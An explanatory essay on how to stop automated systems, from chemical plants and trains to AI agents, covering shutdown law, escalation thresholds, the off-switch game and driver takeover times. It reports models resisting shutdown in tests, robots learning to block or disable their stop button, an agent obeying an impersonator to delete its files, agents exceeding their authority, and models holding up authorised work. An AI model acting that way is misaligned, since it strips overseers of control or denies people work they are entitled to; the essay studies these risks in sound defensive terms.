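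In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A reactor holds hot material under pressure, and shutting the wrong valve can start a runaway reaction. Engineers therefore plan the order of shutdown in advance. An automatic layer of sensors, logic and valves takes the process to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly build this layer so that a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown.

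Authority to shut down a plant is also narrower. American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. A worker who notices a leak may only refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit to order one.

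A train that stops on the line endangers the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of a following train. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed with caution. If he received no further signal, he had to treat that as a danger signal. Everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, had to carry detonators on duty.

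Passengers never got the same power over the train. On current trains their alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out safely. This is sensible engineering, but a control that leaves the decision to somebody else should at least confirm to the person using it that the message arrived. When a carriage filled with smoke at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track.

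Perez's fourth case is the AI agent, which combines these difficulties. An agent's work is spread over a model, various tools, cloud servers and other companies' systems. The developer, the company using the agent and the cloud operator can each stop only part of it. Knowledge is also divided, since the user may see the harm while only the developer understands the model. Unlike a train or a reactor, an agent may also act to get around a stop control.

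### Stopping an agent that has already sent a payment

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices and pays them through the bank's online service. At 10:00 it instructs the bank to pay €48,000 into an account that a fraudster has put on an invoice. A clerk notices at 10:02. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, as an opinion piece in Gulf News points out with a similar example.

A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into actions, such as an order to the bank. Perez lists at least six places where someone can stop such a system: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply.

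The clerk may first think of ending the agent's process. This prevents the agent from starting more payments unless someone restarts the program on another server, but it does not affect the €48,000. Stopping only the model does less, because the program can still carry out instructions it has already received.

Her colleagues then revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give the program access to the bank and to the company's records. After that, even a restarted copy can't log in. How well this works depends on how the credentials were set up. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that cover only its task and, where possible, expire quickly. If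 the agent uses the accounts department's login instead, revoking that login also locks out the people who need to call off the payment.

Cutting the agent's network access deals with sessions that are still open and any keys her colleagues forgot. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting network access and communication with the servers that run the model. But an agent that loses one connection may try another. The instruction is also in the bank's system by now, where none of these measures applies.

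Someone therefore has to ask the bank to cancel the payment, through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent. If the payment is still pending, the bank may be able to withdraw it. If it has gone through, the company has to ask for its money back and may not get it.

The last job is to find out what else the agent did. It may have paid other invoices, saved the fraudster's account number in the supplier's record, emailed confirmations or scheduled a second instalment. Staff need the agent's logs to check, and Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy them. Gulf News adds that a dashboard that shows no activity can make a problem look resolved while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It advises completing these checks before anyone restarts the agent, and deciding beforehand who may approve the restart.

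People might think of the steps in this order, but it would be better for one person to ring the bank at 10:02 while another shuts down the agent, because the payment is the only part that will soon be irreversible. Staff should make sure that someone else can cancel the payment before they revoke the credentials that created it. A plan like this is hard to invent in two minutes, but companies can write it in advance and rehearse it, much as process plants have written shutdown procedures.

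A company can also take steps in advance to make stopping easier. If the bank holds every payment from the agent for an hour, a clerk who notices the fraud after two minutes has 58 minutes left to cancel the payment. Gulf News suggests the simpler measure of letting the agent review invoices but not release money or change bank details.

The NCSC's advice is mostly about this kind of preparation. The agency asks organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs, to name the people responsible for its operation, and not to rely only on the safeguards that come with the model. For riskier uses it recommends a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent can reach only what its task requires. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes a four-level scale of network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model on the organisation's own machines. The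 NCSC intends to replace its interim August text with formal guidance.

In earlier guidance, the NCSC asks teams to establish before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote with agencies from four other countries, also suggests considering whether the task needs an agent. For example, an organisation could eliminate a repetitive process of little value instead of automating it.

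Some models have acted against their own shutdown in tests, so stop controls should not depend on the model's cooperation. Perez argues that a model's output can't prevent a shutdown unless the surrounding program acts on it, and people can stop that program with ordinary measures such as revoking a key. This is reassuring only if the agent can't alter those measures, and the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them.

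An agent can also stop too readily. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator because a needless stop there usually does limited harm. For an agent with access to money or records, Perez wants a separate mechanism to verify who is giving the command and whether they are authorized to give it. However, verification takes time and may exclude a bystander who can see the damage but has no account.

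OpenAI has a rule for the staff who monitor its systems that works something like a dead-man device. According to Gulf News, staff should pause the relevant activity after a monitoring alert of the highest severity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the pause. But software can do a lot in 30 minutes, and the fraudulent payment described above took one instruction.

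### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop control on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

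These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Perez criticises Article 14 for requiring a button without settling how people should use it. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which for an agent would depend on at which of the six places somebody stopped it and what they preserved. It also doesn't specify what evidence justifies a halt or what happens if a halt comes too late. Public authorities can restrict a product or have it recalled, but they have no power over the button. Perez also objects that the deployer has to judge the risk largely from instructions that the provider wrote.

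Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so he goes too far in claiming that the Act is silent on the overseer's expertise. The article provides a legal basis for training people to intervene. But without a standard for what those people should be able to do, a deployer could satisfy the requirement with an hour-long slide presentation.

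Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or physical injury, though the company or user may refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers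 have to fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

The remaining four instruments mostly concern ending a service or someone's right to use it. California's act on labelling AI-generated content is an example. If a licensee modifies a system so that it can no longer attach the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

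The figure of seven out of forty somewhat understates how much the law deals with stopping. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which have much the same content and impose no duty to stop anything. Counting them as one gives seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, which tend to contain the rules for automated cars. His survey shows that laws written for AI in general rarely deal with stopping, while some older industries have detailed rules.

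Those industries also have rules for what happens after a stop. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. A locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. That left nothing running to supply the air brakes. The handbrakes alone couldn't hold the train, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how to secure a stopped train.

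Aviation has rules for returning grounded aircraft to service. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, aircraft in the air could complete their flights and then had to stay on the ground. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020 after listing the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. According to Perez, no AI instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

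The United States has no AI-specific law that lets anyone order a running system to halt, but an export-control directive has had that effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It disputed the evidence for the order and restored access in stages after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. The directive was a poor substitute for a stop rule because it only restricted who could use the models and set no conditions for stopping them.

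Perez would require every company that controls one of the six places to keep the ability to stop the system there, under a joint plan written before deployment. He would also let a public agency order cloud and hosting companies to halt a specific activity if it threatens serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming. These limits matter because a needless stop also does damage, and more people will depend on agents as they spread. But meeting these requirements takes time, and Perez concedes that courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

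American legislators have proposed narrower powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend an identified pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined type of incident. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

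Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that asks officials and outside experts to consider a compulsory emergency shutoff for the most advanced models. He named experts five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order does not require companies to install anything and that recommendations are due by 16 November. The experts will have to decide how much a shutoff should cover. The vetoed bill's definition of a full shutdown included the training run, the model and any derivatives under the developer's control, but did not extend to the servers and accounts through which somebody else's agent acts, or to payments already pending at a bank.

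## When a machine should stop itself or ask a person

If a bank holds an agent's payments for an hour, a clerk has time to catch a fraud, but she has to notice it herself. The agent could ask her before it pays. If it asked about every invoice, the company would save little by using an agent, so somebody has to decide which actions it should ask about.

### What a question costs and what it saves

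Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action causes a loss L. If the agent doesn't ask, the average loss is pL. A question costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d, so an average loss of p(1 − d)L remains even if the agent asks. Asking is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

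p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent pays invoices, a wrong payment loses $2,000, a review costs $5, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments. The agent should ask for a review whenever the chance that a payment is wrong exceeds 5 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.31%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the threshold rises to 0.83%. A payment with a 0.5% chance of being wrong is therefore worth showing to the first reviewer but not to the second. More wrong payments go out with the weaker reviewer, so a high threshold may mean the company needs a better one.

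The rule leaves out the chance that the reviewer blocks a correct payment. If she often does, the designer has to add the average cost of those mistakes to c.

Pattern-recognition researchers call such a rule a reject option. C. K. Chow worked one out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. The machine should decline to name a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models. It defines the right answer as whatever the person would have chosen, so its reviewer never errs and d equals 1.

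They also prove that the average cost grows with any systematic bias in the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. When the threshold is this low, even a small bias matters. If the invoice agent overestimates its chance of being right by one percentage point, it won't ask the better reviewer until the true chance of an error is 1.31%, about four times the proper threshold.

In a related approach, learning to defer, the machine learns from examples which cases a person handles better than it does. An agent may be equally unsure about a handwritten invoice and one in a foreign currency, but it should ask only about the handwritten one if the reviewer reads handwriting well but knows nothing about exchange rates. The value of d in the formula then varies from case to case.

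An agent on a long task also has to choose when to ask for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that updates its estimated chance of success as it works and hands over to a stronger model, rather than to a person, when that has the higher expected value. The method did well in simulation as long as the agent's estimates were well calibrated, meaning that tasks it gave a 70% chance of success succeeded about 70% of the time.

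### When there are more questions than the reviewer can answer

The rule treats each action separately, as if the reviewer had nothing else to do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour and 5 of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. The reviewer then gets about 44 flags an hour, of which about one in ten marks a harmful action. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 89 minutes of work every hour.

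A lone reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag falls behind by 14 flags an hour, and would have to spend only about 80 seconds on each to keep up. Most of the flags are for harmless actions because there are so many of those actions. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of them instead of 4%, the reviewer could just keep up by working without a break.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. It recommends treating reviewers' attention as limited and reserving it for selected cases. In one comparison it cites, targeted escalation raised the detection rate for covert misbehaviour by about 15% over spreading the same attention across all cases. That result comes from a single test at a single false-alarm rate.

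Two systems with nearly the same accuracy may also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%, probably because the latter's uncertainty better indicated where its errors were. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would miss a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

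An overloaded reviewer may also start approving requests without properly checking them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. In the formula, each additional question lowers d for later ones.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) proposes that designers choose the escalation rate, or how often a system asks a person to review an action, as a safety setting. He simulated a guard program that scores a coding agent's actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, her capacity. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. If her capacity is 25 requests, she reaches that minimum at the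 65th.

| Requests the reviewer can handle reliably | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating every action is less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them. Reviewer capacity matters even more. A reviewer who can handle 50 requests lets less through when she sees every action (39%) than one who can handle 25 at the best escalation rate (42%). A company might therefore gain more from adding a second reviewer than from tuning the threshold.

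Turan says that this pattern follows from his assumptions about how reviewers tire, and that he did not measure any people. The failure rates are also high partly because he deliberately chose 125 difficult actions for the test set. The simulation does show that a designer who ignores fatigue can pick the wrong threshold. When Turan left fatigue out and weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

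People may also disagree on whether an action is wrong. In his study, a language model labeled the 125 actions in three roles. As the "pragmatic" reviewer, it called 87 of them safe, and as the "cautious" one, only 45. Human reviewers might differ more or less than this, but a company has to settle such disagreements before it can estimate p.

### Why a machine would let itself be stopped

A machine with a goal may have a reason to avoid oversight, because it can't reach the goal if somebody switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such a machine would do better to leave its off switch enabled. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it intends to do and let her decide. The robot's only goal is to benefit her, but it is uncertain about how much she would value the action.

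Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person overseeing it and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If she is a perfect judge, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is the robot's best option, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = +6.

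Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This is negative when e exceeds 6/14, or about 43%, in which case the robot should switch itself off without consulting her.

A more confident robot has less reason to defer. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth +7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so deferring is better only if she errs less than about 18% of the time. A robot certain that the action is good would expect to do worse by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes this is the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of an autonomous car carrying an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would, for the same reason, act without deferring to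 a competent adult.

They also consider a person who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. This strengthens the case for deferring to her, because she is least likely to make the mistakes that would do the most harm.

The argument works because the robot can learn something about what she wants from her decision. A conventional agent takes its reward function as given, so it learns nothing from being switched off and only loses the chance to earn reward. If the robot treats her decision as a random event, deferring to her never beats the better of the other two options.

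The proof applies to an abstract robot and depends on demanding assumptions. The robot has to be designed to pursue what is good for the person, with the right degree of uncertainty about what that is. The person has to know what the action is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by treating the value as known to her and unknown to the robot. A reviewer with 80 seconds per flag often won't know it. The original game also has no penalty for asking, so a designer can't use it to determine how often a robot should defer.

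### Learning from interruptions

Many machines learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions and repeat those that earn reward. Such a machine could learn to avoid or seek interruption. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed how to prevent both, under the name safe interruptibility.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how a robot could learn by accident to avoid being stopped. An operator sometimes presses a button to stop the robot when it is about to do something dangerous. In one trial the robot happens to block the way to the button. That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot learns to block the way again, even without any concept of a button.

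A simulated grid world illustrates a robot's incentive to disable the button that interrupts it. The robot earned 10 points for every time step at its workplace and lost 1 for every step elsewhere. In a trial of 1,000 steps without interruptions, it earned 9,967 points. When a simulated human began pressing the button after the robot had finished learning, the total fell to 5,655. A robot that was still learning could win back most of the difference by making a short detour to disable the button.

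Hiding the stop button doesn't reliably prevent a robot from learning to avoid interruption, because it may still discover that trials last longer after it locks a door. Rewarding the robot to make up for each interruption works only if the amount is exactly right. Too little leaves an incentive to avoid the button, and too much creates an incentive to get itself stopped.

According to Riedl and Harrison, Orseau and Armstrong proved that a modified learning algorithm can solve the problem. The modification keeps events after an interruption from changing the values the machine has learned for earlier situations. It works only if one of the algorithm's parameters changes slowly enough, and engineers have to find the right schedule by experiment.

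Riedl and Harrison propose that the button instead connect the robot's software to a simulation of its surroundings. The software continues to earn reward there while the operator moves the real robot to safety. They report only preliminary tests in simple grid worlds. Like Arnold and Scheutz's ethical core, the method depends on a realistic simulation. If the simulated task is easier than the real one, the robot may learn to get itself interrupted.

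If developers reward an agent only for finishing tasks quickly, each question it asks lowers its reward, so training will discourage it from asking.

### Stopping rules written in advance

Estimating p, d and L for every action is hard, so many designers use categories instead. An early example is *Governing Lethal Behavior*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for armed robots. Its abstract, reproduced by the arts and research network FoAM, recommends suppressing unethical behaviour after the fact and building ethical constraints into the robot's behaviour from the start. The constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin also recommends "affective functions" that adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical action, and a mechanism that advises operators of their responsibility for deploying the robot. He called the system "potentially suitable", and his recommendations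 are not evidence that a robot can apply the laws of war correctly.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose a similar check for AI agents. Before each consequential action, the agent has to compare what it intends to do with a set of written rules, and then proceed, correct its plan or escalate. It escalates in three situations:

- A rule forbids the action, and no change to the plan would make it acceptable.
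- The action is irreversible.
- It is unclear whether the rules permit the action.

These conditions roughly match two terms of the formula. A forbidden or irreversible action tends to have a large L, and unclear permission suggests a high p. None of the conditions depends on c or d. Sending an email is irreversible, so an agent that applied the second condition literally would ask before sending each one and might wear out its reviewer.

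Bandara and colleagues tested the design on a software agent that manages a supermarket chain's supplies. They ran four scenarios ten times each, with different wording, and the agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. All 19 of its escalations were justified. In one scenario, a rule required human approval for orders above $10,000, and the agent escalated a $45,000 order in nine of the ten runs.

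The missed escalation in the tenth run matters more than the absence of false alarms. The agent should have escalated in 20 of the 40 runs and failed to in one of those. With so few runs, a miss rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%. An ordinary program could enforce a $10,000 limit without ever misreading the request. Bandara and colleagues argue that rules within the agent's own reasoning are more robust than an external filter, but they didn't test a filter on the same scenarios. They do recommend adding one where a company needs certainty.

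Singapore's governance model for autonomous agents, launched in January 2026, applies the same idea to a whole organisation. According to an opinion piece on Digi.no, a Norwegian technology news site, the model replaces continuous human monitoring with checkpoints where people approve only critical and irreversible steps. Technical limits restrict what the agents can reach between checkpoints, and "watchdog" agents raise an alarm when they detect unusual behaviour. The piece presents this as an example for Norway to follow but cites no results from organisations that have used it.

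All these designs need someone to write the rules. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a company's own rules can limit which resources its agent reaches but do not settle whose authority the agent is acting under. They propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person and having software check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal documents as it works. They list empirical validation as an open question.

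### Whether language-model agents ask at the right moments

Since the start of 2026, several groups have measured when language models ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, along with a hint and the hint's accuracy. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

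That point was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, which would suit a company where a review costs nearly half as much as an error. It was 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which would suit a company where a review costs about a tenth as much as an error. Both are well below the 99.7% that the invoice example calls for. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, so a company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its system asks a person.

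The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, overestimating it in about two-thirds of the conditions. Telling them that an error was four times as bad as a review helped most when they could also reason at length before deciding. With both, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about escalating rose from 65% to 87%. After further training on worked examples, another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right almost every time. However, the prompt gave the accuracy of the hint, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up accuracy figures, and its score dropped to about 84%.

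In practice, an agent has to discover for itself that information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing or obscuring information in 300 programming and database tasks. For instance, one task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the gaps often become apparent only after it has started work. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

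Those results, from April 2026, are already obsolete. In an early version of Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with about 28%. The leaderboard now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80% and GPT-6 Astra at about 65%. If these scores still measure the share of tasks solved within three attempts, as the early ones did, the best model has closed most of the gap.

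Training probably explains some of the improvement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant and sufficient questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and what it learned from one type of task carried over to the other. But the simulated colleague in their tests always knows the answer and never gets tired, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would use a real person's time well. Every task also contains at least three gaps, so agents are never tested on recognising when they don't need to ask.

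*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one task and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models with 59.5%, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that this ability was largely independent of how well a model completes tasks, so general progress may not be enough.

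Some agents recognised the problem too late. One agent was asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. It cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported that it couldn't complete the request. In the terms of the first section, the agent noticed, interpreted and decided correctly, but too late for stopping to save the traveller's original flight.

An agent may also have every fact it needs but lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on instructions such as "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent can reasonably follow that instruction by moving a file to the trash, but it should ask before deleting the file permanently. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite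 in 20%.

Pochampally then gave the models tools and had them carry out the tasks instead of judging a proposed action. All ten became less likely to stop and ask, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of this drop may be harmless, because an agent that chooses its own action can move something to the trash instead of permanently deleting it, and then has less reason to ask. Still, a company that tests an agent only by asking what it would do is likely to overestimate how often it will stop.

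Pochampally cites related studies with similar findings. In *AuthorizationBench*, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first. In *SteerBench-Work*, models that only judged a proposed action made the opposite mistake, holding up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

Three of the models Pochampally tested did much better with an explicit written policy, making the correct decision at least 97% of the time. An instruction such as "ask before you delete anything permanently" is therefore likely to work better than leaving an agent to infer the rule. This supports the first two of Bandara and colleagues' conditions, which a company can spell out in advance. The third, unclear permission, requires the agent to recognise for itself that the rules don't cover its situation, and Pochampally's models were least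 reliable when instructions were ambiguous.

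## Experiments on how fast people respond

When a car asks its driver to take over, or an agent asks its user for a decision, the request doesn't help until the person responds. Takeover time is the time from the machine's request, or from the first visible sign of trouble, to the person's first effective action. Researchers have measured it mostly in drivers, and the natural baseline is a driver whose foot is already on the accelerator.

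A driver who knows exactly when and where a brake signal will appear can move her foot to the brake in about 0.7 seconds. She takes about 1.25 seconds to respond to something common but unexpected, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when an object suddenly moves into her path. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 24 metres farther in 1.5 seconds than in 0.7 seconds. Researchers dispute how widely these averages apply, because urgency affects response time as well as expectation. For example, drivers who are close to the stop line when a traffic light turns yellow typically respond in under a second.

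### Taking over from an automated car

A driver who has handed over the steering and the pedals has to look up, put down whatever she is holding, find the controls and work out what is happening on the road before she can take over. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested how much warning she needs.

Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a motion-based simulator of a car that drove itself at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the participants that the system was flawless and would call them if it needed them, and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an accident in the lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the participants were then five seconds from the accident, and half were seven. The researchers left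 out four people who had already noticed the accident, so the results cover 28.

| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, mean (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First steering, mean (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |

Drivers who had two more seconds of warning took at least one second longer to act. Three drivers with the shorter warning made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a few of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first, so some would have hit a car in their blind spot if there had been one.

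Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers respond faster but less well with five seconds' warning than with seven. Their evidence that the responses are worse is thin. The drivers' peak acceleration, a measure of how violently they braked or swerved, averaged 6.8 m/s² after the shorter warning and 5.7 m/s² after the longer one, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The contrast with ordinary driving is much clearer. Thirteen other employees drove the same road by hand, and their peaks averaged 2.9 m/s² with five seconds' warning and 1.8 m/s² with seven. People who had been looking at a screen handled the car more roughly with seven seconds' warning than people already driving did with five.

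Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments that measured how quickly drivers took back control from an automated vehicle. The experiments had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

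Much of this range reflects what drivers chose to do. They took longer when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and her motivation to do so. A driver with 30 seconds to respond may sensibly check her mirrors and adjust her seat before touching the wheel. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, although older people are slower in laboratory reaction tests. They conclude that carmakers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average response time, and would do better to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors.

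More time probably improves the quality of the takeover too, but the evidence comes from an older, smaller review of eleven experiments, which Zhang and colleagues summarize in their meta-analysis. The meta-analysis itself measured only takeover time. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, nevertheless credit Zhang and colleagues with finding that longer time budgets improve performance.

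### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If its driver responds after t seconds, the distance it needs to stop is:

speed × t + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 30t + 75 metres

A driver who responds in 3 seconds needs 165 metres to stop, and one who responds in 8 seconds needs 315. If the car warns of a hazard 200 metres ahead, the first driver stops with 35 metres to spare. The second hits it at full speed, because the car covers the 200 metres in 6.7 seconds, before she brakes. A driver has to respond within about 4.2 seconds to stop in time. One who responds after 5 seconds hits the obstacle at about 62 km/h.

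An average response time can hide the slow responses that lead to crashes. Suppose ten drivers all respond in 3 seconds, while in a second group of ten, nine respond in 2 seconds and one in 8. The second group is faster on average, at 2.6 seconds, but its slowest driver crashes and nobody in the first group does. A carmaker that compared two warning sounds by average response time could choose the one that leads to more crashes.

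Takeover times have a long tail. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was urgent, as they would before a planned motorway exit. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper. Those reading were slower on average, and their times varied more. According to Eriksson's later thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, the times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds. The longest was more than twice the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 guarantees a driver before the car may begin to stop itself.

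*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that without time pressure the median driver took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers in urgent experiments, depending on what she had been doing. Some of the 25 seconds was therefore choice, and the same person might have been quicker in an emergency. But a designer can't count on this, since a driver reading a newspaper may not know there is one. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for the whole range of times rather than the average. Eriksson's thesis suggests covering the 5th to the 95th percentile, as seat designers do with body sizes. That would be too lenient for an emergency, because it leaves out the slowest 5%.

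Zhang and colleagues collected experiments that changed one condition at a time, which makes it possible to say what slows people down.

| Condition | Increase in average takeover time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The request is only visual, with no sound or vibration | 1.41 s | 4 or 5 studies |
| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 s | 6 or more |
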